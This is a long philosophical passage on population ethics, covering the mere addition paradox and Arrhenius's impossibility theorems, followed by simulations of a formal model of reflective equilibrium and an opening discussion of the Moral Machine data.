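The total view ranks the original three populations, from best to worst, as B, A+, A, so it gives up the quality judgment. The average view and the critical-level view both rank them A, B, A+. Both give up the mere addition judgment, and the paradox alone can't distinguish them. Their rankings of C differ. The average view ranks C below A because the new people lower the average, while the critical-level view ranks C above A because the new people's welfare of 70 exceeds the critical level of 60.

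The critical level can also vary. Any level above 50 gives the same ranking of A, B and A+, so infinitely many versions of the view resolve the contradiction in the same way. Two versions disagree about whether it is better to add a person whose welfare falls between their critical levels. A level of 45 resolves the contradiction less well, because it ranks B above A and A above A+, which gives up both the quality judgment and the mere addition judgment.

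Anna could instead decide that some populations cannot be ranked. Suppose one population is better than another only if it scores higher at every critical level from 0 to 60. B is then better than A+, but A cannot be ranked against either of them because it scores lowest at 0 and highest at 60. This preserves the mere addition and equality judgments, but only part of the quality judgment, since B is not better than A but A is not better than B either. Qizilbash (2007) sets out a related response in *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness*, in which such outcomes are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither better than one another nor equally good.

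John Broome objects that this makes neutrality implausibly "greedy". Suppose a million people at 40 join A while everyone already there drops from 100 to 90. The addition was supposed to be neutral and the drop is clearly bad, so the result should be worse than A. But it scores higher than A at a critical level of 0, so on this view it does not count as worse. Qizilbash replies that this is not a decisive objection to parity.

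### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

No theory that ranks every pair of populations can accept mere addition and equality as general principles and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Yew-Kwang Ng proved a result of this kind in 1989, and Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, describe it as a choice between accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and violating one of the two principles. Applying each principle once is enough to show the problem. Mere addition implies that adding 199 million people at welfare level 1 to A does not make the outcome worse, and equality implies that 200 million people at level 2 are better than this enlarged population, because they have a higher average and no inequality.

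The obvious response is to give up mere addition. Parfit himself thought that most people would find it easy to believe that adding lives only just worth living makes an outcome worse. But Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that giving it up does not remove the problem. His theorem shows that no complete and transitive ranking based only on welfare can satisfy all six of these conditions:

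- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
- **Addition:** if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are even worse off.
- **Limited priority for bad lives:** for some number of excellent lives, adding them and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.
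- **No Repugnant Conclusion:** some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
- **No Sadistic Conclusion:** adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with lives worth living.
- **No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion:** an unequal population is never better than an equal one of the same size with a higher average.

The proof uses four levels of welfare, all barely above zero, with level 4 the highest. Let P be a population of excellent lives that is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. Now compare four others:

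- Q is P with *n* more excellent lives and one slightly bad life.
- R is P with *n* + 1 people at level 4.
- S is P with a very large number of people at level 3.
- T has as many people as S, all at level 2.

Limited priority makes Q at least as good as R, for a suitable *n*. R is also at least as good as S. P is at least as good as a population the size of S with everyone at level 4, which is at least as good as S because it is equal and has a higher average. So if R were worse than S, it would also be worse than P, and adding the people at level 4 would be bad. The addition condition would then make it at least as bad to add the larger group at level 3, so R would be at least as good as S, a contradiction. S is better than T by dominance, so Q is better than T.

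The other conditions imply the opposite. Suppose we replace the slightly bad life in Q with a very large number of people at level 1. Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion requires this new population to be at least as good as Q. If the new population is the same size as T and its average is below level 2, avoiding the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion requires T to be at least as good as the new population, and therefore at least as good as Q.

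Each theory in the next table gives up at least one of the conditions. Ng's theory behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. Theodore Sider's theory counts the best-off person's welfare in full and gives less and less weight to each person below. Maximin compares populations only by the welfare of their worst-off people.

| Theory | What it gives up in Ng's conflict | What it gives up in Arrhenius's theorem |
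|---|---|---|
| Total view | No Repugnant Conclusion | No Repugnant Conclusion |
| Average view | Mere addition | No Sadistic Conclusion |
| Critical-level view | Mere addition | No Sadistic Conclusion |
| Ng's theory | Mere addition | No Sadistic Conclusion |
| Sider's theory | Equality | No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |
| Maximin | Mere addition | Limited priority for bad lives |

With the earlier numbers, the average and critical-level views both lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding a million people at 40 to A lowers the average to 70, while adding 100,000 people at −50 lowers it only to about 86. With a critical level of 60, the happy million reduce the value of the outcome by 20 million and the miserable 100,000 reduce it by 11 million. Both views therefore imply that adding the miserable people is better. Someone who adopted either view to settle the mere addition paradox would also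 have to accept this verdict about a case outside the paradox.

Sider's theory can rank one person at welfare 65 and another at 25 above two people at 50, if the second person's welfare counts half as much as the first's. Because of results like this, Sider does not endorse the theory. Maximin avoids all three named conclusions, but it implies that one slightly bad life outweighs any number of excellent ones.

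An impossibility theorem alone does not show that every one of its conditions is needed for the contradiction. The total view violates only the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion, so giving up that ban is enough to remove the contradiction. The average view and maximin show the same for the conditions they violate. Giving up dominance is another minimal repair, because a ranking that treats all populations as equally good satisfies the other five conditions. Nobody would accept that ranking, so the number of minimal repairs overstates the number of serious options.

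### Escaping the theorems

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not resolve every contradiction either. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) replaces the ban on it with a weaker condition. Roughly, adding some number of excellent lives must be at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. The total view still violates this condition. On that view, a million people at −100 and 201 million at 1 are better than a million people at 100, since their welfare adds up to 101 million rather than 100 million. The paper shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy this condition together with a version of dominance, limits on the priority given to the worst-off and the best-off, and a weak ban on sadism.

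This theorem does not assume that every population can be ranked against every other, so leaving some unranked no longer avoids the contradiction. It does assume that a finite number of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. A theory that denied this might satisfy the theorem's conditions, but it would have to explain where a series of slight losses would stop short of a lower level of welfare.

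A resolution must also avoid several theorems, and *Reconstructing Arrhenius* sets out six whose conditions partly overlap. All six include equal dominance, the requirement that a population whose members are equally well off is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off. Giving up equal dominance would therefore avoid all six theorems, but it is one of the hardest conditions to doubt. Revising as few judgments as possible is a poor rule when people hold some judgments more firmly than others. A formal account of reflective equilibrium needs some other way to trade off judgments against principles.

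Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested giving up transitivity instead. Anna could then keep all her comparisons, even though they run in a circle. But Arrhenius, in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, shows that the theorems can be proved without assuming transitivity. One way is to replace claims about which population is better with claims about which one a person ought to choose. The result is a dilemma in which every choice is wrong.

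Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered beliefs must be false, and that we seem forced to accept that no moral theory can be justified. The second conclusion follows from the theorem only if a justified theory has to preserve every considered judgment, and reflective equilibrium allows people to give judgments up. The theorem does show that anyone who builds a consistent theory from these judgments has to reject something that seemed compelling.

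### Evidence about which judgment to give up

If nearly everyone were less sure of one judgment than of the others, that judgment would be the natural one to give up. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, studied people's judgments about such cases in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. One experiment, with 482 Americans, came close to testing mere addition. Participants compared a civilization of 1,000 people at welfare 100 with one that also had another 1,000 people at 10, 50 or 90. The researchers told them that inequality would cause no problems because the two groups would never meet. Some participants had to answer quickly, and others had to reflect first.

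On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the two were equally good and higher numbers favoured the larger civilization, the average answers were:

| Welfare of the extra people | Quick answers | Answers after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 90 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

Participants tended to reject mere addition when the extra people were much less happy than the rest, but this tendency was weaker after reflection. Participants also tended to prefer a higher average where that preference is hardest to defend. A different group, who started with 1,000 people at −100, on average thought it better if another 1,000 people at −90 also existed, which would raise the average to −95 by adding unhappy people.

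The same participants then answered a general question about adding people. On average, they said it was good to add happy people who were less happy than the existing average, and bad to add unhappy people who were less unhappy than the existing average. Of those who had judged happy populations, 27% favoured totals in the general question but averages in the specific comparisons, as did 35% of those who had judged unhappy populations. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people evaluate each population as a whole when they compare two side by side, but focus on the new people when asked about adding them. Anna would have to decide which view of the case to trust, as she did with joint and separate judgments about killing.

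The quality judgment had more support. On average, the 461 participants in another experiment were roughly undecided between 1,000 people at 100 and 100,000 people at 70, but they favoured the 1,000 over even a billion people at 50. The researchers did not test lives barely above zero, but they think people would probably reject the Repugnant Conclusion.

Reflection moved answers towards totals in this experiment too. The prompt only asked people to think hard about a few questions, and adding up welfare is easier to do deliberately than at a glance, so this shift may not be a reason to trust the total view more. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, notes that some of the results seem contradictory. For example, participants wanted about 72% of a population to be extremely happy before the happy people outweighed the extremely unhappy remainder. Yet participants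 in another experiment thought adding one extremely happy person was about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad. Because the experiments were different, these answers do not show that any one person contradicted themselves.

Specialists also disagree about how to resolve these contradictions, but many no longer reject a theory just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers agreed that such a theory can still be adequate. They also agreed that many plausible principles imply the conclusion, that this is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They did not endorse the conclusion or any particular theory.

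Some people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion think our intuitions about it are unreliable, because we cannot grasp very large numbers or because we imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. Others take the impossibility theorems as an argument for accepting it. But problems with large numbers also affect some of the other conditions in those theorems. Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion, for example, requires judgments about adding any number of people. If Anna distrusts all such judgments, she has fewer conflicts to resolve but also fewer judgments to guide her.

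Another argument in the statement is that rejecting the total view does not avoid repugnant results. Suppose a million people already exist, each with a welfare of −100. Adding 1,000 people at 100 raises the average to about −99.8, while adding a million people at 1 raises it to −49.5. The average view therefore ranks adding the million mediocre lives above adding the thousand excellent ones. Some signatories add that the enormous populations in Parfit's argument may never be possible, and that theories that rank those populations differently may still give the same answer in every choice people actually face. In that case, how the contradiction is resolved would matter less in practice than the theorems suggest.

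### Leaving conflicts unrepaired

Value pluralists reject the assumption, shared by every response so far, that a contradiction means something must be given up. They hold that there are several distinct values that no common scale can measure. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz draws on philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams to argue that moral truths may not form a system. He contrasts them with truths about geography. Anna must be mistaken if she believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that Prague is west of Paris, but she may be right to believe both that honesty requires her to tell a friend the truth and that kindness requires her not to. Thomas Nagel explains the contrast by saying that "our evaluative beliefs are not part of the attempt to describe a single world".

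Williams took regret as evidence that a duty can remain real even when someone is right not to fulfil it. Someone who discovers a factual error simply drops the false belief. But if Anna breaks a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger, she may regret it and still owe her friend an apology, even though she made the right choice.

Someone can hold two conflicting moral judgments without accepting a formal contradiction. "Anna ought to keep her promise" and "Anna ought to help the stranger" are inconsistent only if we also assume that she cannot do both, that nobody ought to do the impossible, and that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Williams gave up the last assumption, so he could keep both judgments.

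It is less clear how pluralism helps with population ethics. A pluralist can say without contradiction that population A is better in quality of life and population B in total welfare. But the judgments in the mere addition paradox are about which population is better overall. Someone who is firmly convinced that A is better overall has already weighed quality against quantity, and separating the two values again does not show which of her overall judgments is wrong.

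The view also affects how well people can fill gaps in their moral judgments. Queloz borrows an example from Nicholas Rescher, in which an *x* occupies one square of a three-by-three grid. Several statements describe its position, and anyone who loses one statement can infer it from the others. If moral truths lack such connections, people can infer fewer missing verdicts from the ones they have. Queloz raises this as a problem for language models that learn from incomplete moral data, but it would limit people in the same way.

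He expects such disorder because people inherited their values from many different traditions, and it would be surprising if these had combined into a neat system. This argument is persuasive if moral truth depends on human practices. Someone who thinks moral truths are independent of those practices can accept the history and conclude only that people's beliefs are disordered.

The main objection to leaving conflicts alone is that people still have to act. A government that can bring about A, A+ or B has to choose one, or let one happen by default. Pluralists accept this, but deny that the choice requires a general ranking. Queloz argues that a person can have reasons for judging that one value matters more in a particular situation, without having a formula that settles every other case. Ruth Chang describes choices between options that are on a par, where the person's own commitments help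 make one choice rational. Queloz's example is choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting, where two people with the same information could reasonably decide differently.

That answer is easier to accept for a career than for a decision about who will exist, since a career choice mostly concerns the chooser's own life. Judging each case separately can also go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose Anna thinks that adding happy people is an improvement, and would accept a small loss of welfare to move from A to A+. If she would do the same to move from A+ to B and from B back to A, she could end up with the original population, but with everyone slightly worse off. She could prevent this by refusing any change that would take her back to A. Her verdict on a pair of populations would then depend on her earlier choices, and two people with identical judgments could end up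 with different populations because they started from different ones.

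## A formal model of reflective equilibrium and how many end states it has

When Anna gives up a judgment to settle one conflict, a principle may fit her remaining judgments better than it did before, and that principle may count against another of them. Reflective equilibrium deals with this by going back and forth between judgments and principles. Philosophers argued for decades about where the process leads without saying exactly how each step works. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned it into rules that a computer can follow. Researchers can now run the process from thousands of starting points and count the different end states.

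### The parts of the model

The model uses a pool of sentences about a topic, such as trolley cases. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or leave it open, so a pool of *n* sentences allows 3^*n* positions. A list of valid arguments shows which sentences follow from which others. The pool and the arguments stay the same throughout.

The person's commitments are the sentences she accepts or rejects at a given moment, and the process starts from her initial commitments. She cannot both accept and reject the same sentence, but her commitments can still contradict each other through the arguments. Her theory is also a set of sentences from the pool, and Beisbart and colleagues call these sentences principles. Unlike her commitments, the theory must be fully consistent. Its content is the principles and everything that follows from them.

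Three measures score each combination of commitments and theory, and 1 is the highest score on each. Account measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. Every commitment that the theory contradicts or does not imply adds 1 to a penalty *x*, and every sentence that the theory settles but the person leaves open adds 0.3. Then

*A* = 1 − (*x*/*n*)².

Systematicity measures how much the theory covers with how few principles. If *p* principles settle *m* sentences, then

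*S* = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*m*)².

Faithfulness measures how much of her starting point the person has kept. If she has dropped or reversed *y* of her initial commitments, then

*F* = 1 − (*y*/*n*)².

New commitments do not reduce faithfulness. Because of the squares, a small mismatch costs very little and a large one costs a lot. The achievement function combines the three measures into one score:

*Z* = *a* · *A* + *s* · *S* + *f* · *F*.

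The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1 and determine how much each measure matters when the measures conflict. Earlier accounts of reflective equilibrium said little about such trade-offs, and Beisbart and colleagues do not say which weights are correct. They mention that the weights might belong to the method itself, depend on the topic, or be up to the person.

The process alternates between two steps. The person first keeps her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest *Z*. She then keeps the theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest *Z*. When several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. She stops when neither step changes anything. This always happens, because there are finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score.

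The process does not always stop at the best combination, since each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues therefore define a full equilibrium separately. In a full equilibrium, no other combination scores higher for the same initial commitments, and the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. A full equilibrium can still leave sentences open if the theory does not settle them.

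### Why Anna gives up the switch verdict

The philosopher Andreas Freivogel illustrates the model with four sentences based on Thomson's 2008 article:

1. It is wrong for a judge to save five hostages from rioters by framing and executing an innocent person.
2. The bystander at the switch may turn the trolley, so that it kills one worker instead of five.
3. The bystander on the footbridge must not push the man to save the five.
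4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Suppose Anna starts by accepting the first three sentences and has no view about the fourth. The fourth sentence implies the framing and footbridge verdicts, but it also implies that the bystander may not turn the trolley. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

Anna first looks for a theory. If she adopts the fourth sentence as her only principle, it contradicts her switch verdict, which adds 1 to the penalty, and settles a sentence she had left open, which adds 0.3. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)² ≈ 0.894. Systematicity is 1, because there is only one principle, and the total score is 0.942. She could instead use her three verdicts as three principles. These match all her verdicts and also imply that the fourth sentence is false, so account rises to 0.994, but systematicity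 falls to 0.75 because it takes three principles to settle four sentences. The total is 0.909, so she adopts the single principle.

She then adjusts her commitments. If she kept the switch verdict alongside the principle that contradicts it, the score would be 0.966. Having no view about the switch would raise it to 0.991. The highest score, 0.994, comes from accepting everything the principle implies, including that the bystander may not turn the trolley. No further change raises the score, and the result is a full equilibrium.

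Thomson gave up the same verdict for a different reason, concerning what the bystander would be willing to suffer himself. In the model, Anna changes her mind because one principle is simpler than three verdicts, and at these weights this simplicity counts for more than keeping one of her initial commitments.

Other weights can reverse the result. The state in which Anna gives up the switch verdict scores 1 − *f*/16, and the state in which she keeps all three verdicts as principles scores 1 − *s*/4. Keeping the verdict therefore scores higher only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. The table applies the rules to the five sets of weights from Freivogel's simulations.

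| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score if she gives up the verdict | Score if she keeps it | Where the process ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.9938 | 0.8625 | gives it up |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.9938 | 0.9125 | gives it up |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.9938 | 0.9500 | keeps it |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.9844 | 0.9500 | keeps it |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.9725 | 0.9750 | keeps it |

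In the third and fourth rows, Anna ends up with the lower-scoring state. At the first step, the three verdicts score higher than the single principle whenever account has more than two and a half times the weight of systematicity, because the principle contradicts a commitment she still holds. Once she has adopted the three verdicts as her theory, changing only the theory or only the commitments lowers the score. To reach the better state she would have to change both at once, which the rules do not allow. So whether she still thinks the bystander may turn the trolley depends on how she searches as well as on what she values in a theory.

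### Two end states from one starting point

Even with fixed weights, one person can have more than one best state. An example from Beisbart and colleagues uses seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the denial of 4. Someone starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7. Sentences 1 and 2 would each make a good principle, because each implies three of her five commitments, but they contradict each other.

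With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, two full equilibria share the highest score of 0.992. In one, the person adopts sentence 1 as her principle, accepts 3, 4 and 5, rejects 2 and 6, and has no view about 7. In the other, she adopts sentence 2, accepts 5, 6 and 7, rejects 1 and 4, and has no view about 3. The two states contradict each other on four of the seven sentences.

When Beisbart and colleagues ran the process, two theories tied at the first step, and a random choice between them led to the second of these states. If the person had started by rejecting sentence 6 instead of accepting it, sentence 1 would have won without a tie, so a single initial judgment can determine whether there are one or two end states.

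The researchers also ran the process on the same seven sentences from 500 random starting points. It ended in a best state 95% of the time, and 75% of those were full equilibria. When they instead varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%. They meant these runs to check that the model worked, and left open how often the end state is unique.

### How often simulated people reach the same end state

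Freivogel addressed that question with a much larger set of simulations. He generated 13,000 random structures, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. The sentences had no content, so an argument might be only that sentences 2 and 5 together imply the denial of sentence 7. For each structure he drew two random sets of initial commitments, which gave 26,000 setups. He used the weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, which he had chosen because they often led to full equilibria. When options tied, the program followed every one.

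The process reached at least one full equilibrium in 13,621 setups, or 52%. Of these, 10,440 (77%) reached exactly one, and the other 23% reached at least two from the same starting point. Freivogel left out the setups that never reached a full equilibrium, arguing that only a full equilibrium counts as justified. That is a reasonable way to test the method at its best, but the 77% therefore applies only to the roughly half of simulated people who reached a full equilibrium.

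Different starting points led to the same end state much less often. Of the 2,444 structures in which both starting points had exactly one full equilibrium, 648 (27%) had the same one for both. This is still more than chance would produce. If a structure had 22 end states and starting points were spread evenly among them, two starting points would share an end state about 5% of the time. The actual chance rate is somewhat higher because some end states attract many more starting points than others.

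Two people can also agree without accepting exactly the same sentences. Freivogel called two positions compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Of the 7,368 pairs of end states he compared, 31% were compatible, while only 7% of the pairs of starting positions that led to them were. Of the pairs that started out compatible, 83% stayed that way, and 27% of the incompatible pairs became compatible.

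Some of this increase comes from each person removing contradictions from her own views. Many of the random starting positions were self-contradictory, which made them incompatible with every other position. Full equilibria are always consistent, so removing those contradictions would have raised the number of compatible pairs even if it had not brought any two people's views closer together.

Freivogel also measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. A sentence on which two people contradict each other lowers the score twice as much as one that only one of them has a view about. The two end states in the seven-sentence example above have a similarity of 0.29. In the main simulations, average similarity rose from 0.46 at the start to 0.57 at the end.

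The end figure is not very high, given that two people who accepted, rejected or left open each sentence at random, with equal probability, would have an average similarity of 0.56. The starting figure was lower because Freivogel had made large and small differences between the paired positions equally common, so pairs that differed a great deal were overrepresented. Part of the rise could come from extreme pairs returning to an ordinary level of disagreement, but that does not explain all of it, since similarity also rose for most pairs that started out fairly alike.

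### Counting the end states for every starting point

In another set of simulations, Freivogel took 30 random structures and ran the process from every possible starting point. With seven sentences, there are 3^7 − 1 = 2,186 starting points, excluding the position with no commitments. The median number of starting points per structure that reached a full equilibrium was 870, but the median number of different end states was only 22.

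In these simulations, around 40 starting points led to each end state on average, so reflective equilibrium did not produce as many outcomes as starting points, as some critics had worried it might. But in all 30 structures, every sentence was accepted in at least one full equilibrium and rejected in at least one other. Nobody could therefore predict a person's final judgment of any sentence without knowing where she started.

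End states varied much less when they came from a single starting point. In just 8 of 30,879 cases, one set of initial commitments led to end states that differed on every sentence, with each sentence accepted in some and rejected in others. Most of the variety therefore came from differences between starting points rather than from ties during the process.

Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist method, which can justify several incompatible positions but not every position. The simulations support this conclusion if the starting points are limited. If a person may start from any judgments, the method still rules out most combinations of verdicts, but it doesn't rule out any individual verdict.

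### The effect of systematicity

According to Freivogel, so many starting points lead to so few end states because systematicity limits which theories people adopt. A theory scores well if it settles many sentences with few principles, and few theories do this. He repeated the simulations with other weights, listed here from the highest weight on systematicity to the lowest.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Exactly one end state | Pairs with the same end state | Compatible end states | Median number of end states |
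|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 23% | 55 |

The last column counts end states across all starting points in the same structure. This count more than triples as the weight on systematicity falls from 0.55 to 0.10. Faithfulness matters too, because people who have to stay close to different starting points tend to end up in different places. The last row also has the highest weight on faithfulness. But the two rows with a systematicity weight of 0.20 have almost the same number of end states, although one weights faithfulness two and a half times as heavily. This suggests that systematicity has the larger effect on the count.

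For example, a pool of seven sentences allows only 14 theories with a single principle, because the principle must be one of the seven sentences or its negation. These theories have the highest possible systematicity. Since a full equilibrium contains exactly what its theory implies, at most 14 end states can rest on one principle. A structure with 16 end states could therefore have as few as two that need more than one principle, but a structure with 55 must have at least 41.

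The share of setups with exactly one end state hardly changes from row to row. Demanding systematic theories mainly makes different starting points converge and does little to remove the ties that a single person faces.

Anna's judgments about cases do not settle how much weight systematicity deserves, because that depends on what a moral theory should be like. Value pluralists who think that moral truths do not form a system would give it little weight. The table suggests that these pluralists would end up with more value systems between them than people who insist on a few general principles.

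### How far the results depend on the rules

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested how much the results depend on the details of the model. They used pools of six to nine sentences, with 50 random structures and 20 starting points for each size, and 36 sets of weights. They also compared four versions of the model, two with the original formulas and two with the squares removed, so that each mismatch counts the same as the one before. In one version of each type, the person could choose any theory or any commitments at each step, as in the original model, and in the other she could change her view of only one sentence at a time. This gave 576,000 setups in total.

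Freivogel and Cacean found about five best states per setup on average, with or without the squares. Some setups had far more, and 42% had only one. Freivogel had earlier found that 77% of successful setups led to a single end state, but the two percentages measure different things. The earlier study counted only full equilibria that the process reached, at weights chosen to favour them. The later one counted every best state, including those that are not full equilibria, at a wide range of weights.

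The process also misses many of the best states. Freivogel and Cacean found that it reached only 49% of them under the original rules. A person who follows every branch may therefore find only one end state and conclude that her judgments determine it, although other combinations score just as well.

In the original version, the average number of best states for a single starting point increased with the weight on systematicity, the opposite of the pattern across different starting points. This is probably because every theory with one principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, however much it implies. As systematicity counts for more of the total score, other differences between these theories matter less, and more of them may tie for best. Strongly favouring systematic theories could therefore reduce the number of value systems across all people while increasing the number open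 to any one person.

Removing the squares has a larger effect. In *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to their report, Freivogel and Cacean prove that the outcome then depends on whether account or faithfulness has more weight. Without squares, each sentence affects the score separately. If the theory contradicts a commitment, bringing that commitment into line adds *a*/*n* to the score for account and subtracts at most *f*/*n* for faithfulness. If *a* is larger than *f*, the change always raises the score, and every best state is a full equilibrium. If *f* is larger, departing from an initial commitment never raises the score, so the person keeps all of them, even those that contradict each other.

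When the two weights are equal, changing a commitment and keeping it can score the same. At three such settings, the average number of best states was between 11 and 32, compared with one to three at most other settings. The original version has no line of settings where such ties occur, and its results change gradually with the weights.

The squares also matter in Anna's case. With them, keeping the switch verdict scores higher than giving it up only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity, whereas twice the weight is enough if they are left out. Beisbart and colleagues use the squares because they think small mismatches should hardly matter, but someone who thinks each lost judgment matters equally could reasonably leave them out. The choice between these views can determine what a person concludes about trolleys, even though it is unlikely to occur to her.

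Full equilibria were much rarer in these simulations than in Freivogel's earlier ones. According to *Full RE States*, another chapter of the report, they made up 11.5% of the best states with the squares and 27.5% without them, and the share fell as the pools grew. The chapter on consistency shows that about a quarter of the best states contained contradictory commitments. At some weights, keeping judgments that cannot all be true raises the score. Anyone who wants to rule out contradictory value systems has to add consistency as a separate requirement, as the definition of a full equilibrium does.

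Versions that change one sentence at a time are closer to how people revise their views, but they are also more likely to stop before reaching a best state. With the original formulas, 76% of the end points were best states when the person could change everything at once, and only 33% when she had to change one sentence at a time. This share fell further as the pools grew. Freivogel and Cacean find that worrying because such versions are most needed for large pools, since neither a computer nor a person can search every combination of a hundred sentences.

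Freivogel and Cacean conclude that the model's behaviour depends so much on the setup that they cannot say which version performs best in general. A count of end states, such as 22, therefore applies only to one set of formulas, weights and pool sizes.

### From seven sentences to human morality

The outcome also depends on which sentences are in the pool. In the trolley example, Anna gives up the switch verdict because the only general principle available to her is the one against killing. Suppose she adds Thomson's original principle to the pool, that a person may make an existing threat fall on fewer people if the means infringe nobody's rights, and takes it to also cover the framing case. This principle agrees with all three of her verdicts and implies that the principle against killing is false. She can adopt it as her only principle and keep everything she started with, which gives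 her a perfect score of 1 whatever the weights are.

The perfect score is possible partly because the model counts principles regardless of how complicated each one is. Thomson's principle is more complicated than the principle against killing, but each counts as one sentence. So would a principle with a long list of exceptions. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping overcomplicated principles out of the pool. Someone would then have to decide which principles are too complicated before the process starts, and that decision could determine the result.

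The model also treats all initial commitments as equally firm, so it cannot represent Shaver's point that most people are surer of the switch verdict than of the principle against it. Suppose the faithfulness formula counted that verdict three times as heavily as the other two, with the original four sentences and the weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The best state, at 0.975, would then be one in which the switch verdict is Anna's only principle and she no longer has any view about framing innocent people or pushing men off bridges. Giving up the switch verdict would score 0.944, and keeping her three original verdicts would still score 0.9125.

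Few people would call that an improvement. It rates so well because a single principle gets the maximum systematicity score even if it implies almost nothing, a flaw that Freivogel and Cacean discuss in *Trivial Endpoints*. They looked for the most extreme cases, in which a person ends up with one principle and no other commitments. These made up less than 1% of the best states in the original version and 8% in the version without squares, so the flaw probably did not distort the overall counts much, though it can still distort a particular case.

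Random arguments differ from moral ones in ways that could raise or lower the number of end states. A principle about killing applies to many similar cases, whereas a random argument connects unrelated sentences. If moral principles apply to more cases than random ones do, fewer theories may explain the same judgments. But philosophers also design principles to fit particular judgments, which adds alternative theories that a random structure would rarely contain.

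Real people also do not start from random commitments. In the trolley survey, participants in every country accepted the sacrifice at the switch more often than the push from the footbridge. Freivogel found that people who start out more alike tend to end up more alike, so the figure of 27% may underestimate how often two people with similar moral educations would share an end state. The result that every sentence was accepted somewhere and rejected somewhere else may also have little practical importance, because it required starting points that included every possible combination of opinions, and hardly anyone starts by accepting that the judge may frame an innocent person.

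A larger pool of sentences probably increases the number of end states. One detailed application of reflective equilibrium, to the principle that people should take precautions against uncertain dangers, involved more than a hundred elements. A pool of a hundred sentences would allow 3^100 positions, or about 5 × 10^47. Freivogel expects a pool that large to create many more ties and therefore more end states. The later simulations do not yet support him, since the average number of best states did not rise between six and nine sentences, but that range is too narrow to show what would happen with a hundred.

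The end states are also often incomplete. In the seven-sentence example, each of the two best states left one sentence open because no principle settled it. Someone who wants a value system that covers every case would have to fill such gaps, and there may be several ways to do so. There can therefore be fewer end states than complete value systems that fit the same starting point.

The simulations reveal more about the method than about morality. They show that even exact rules, fixed weights and a handful of sentences do not guarantee a single result, so any argument that reflection must lead one person to one value system needs a premise beyond reflective equilibrium. The demand for systematic theories can also rule out most positions without relying on any particular moral judgment. The percentages would mean more if researchers replaced the random structures with arguments philosophers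 have made about a topic, and the random starting points with real people's judgments.

Each simulated person also reflects alone and never learns that others have reached different conclusions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community instead and found it surprisingly difficult for its members to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though each was guaranteed to reach one.

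## Whether reflection brings different people to the same view

When simulated people started from different random judgments and each reached exactly one equilibrium, only 27% of pairs reached the same equilibrium. Real people's starting judgments aren't random, since people agree about a great deal before they reflect and their disagreements follow patterns. Whether they would end up with one value system depends on how far apart they start and how reflection changes their differences.

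### How far apart people start

The Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare, provides the largest body of evidence. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, number and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas.

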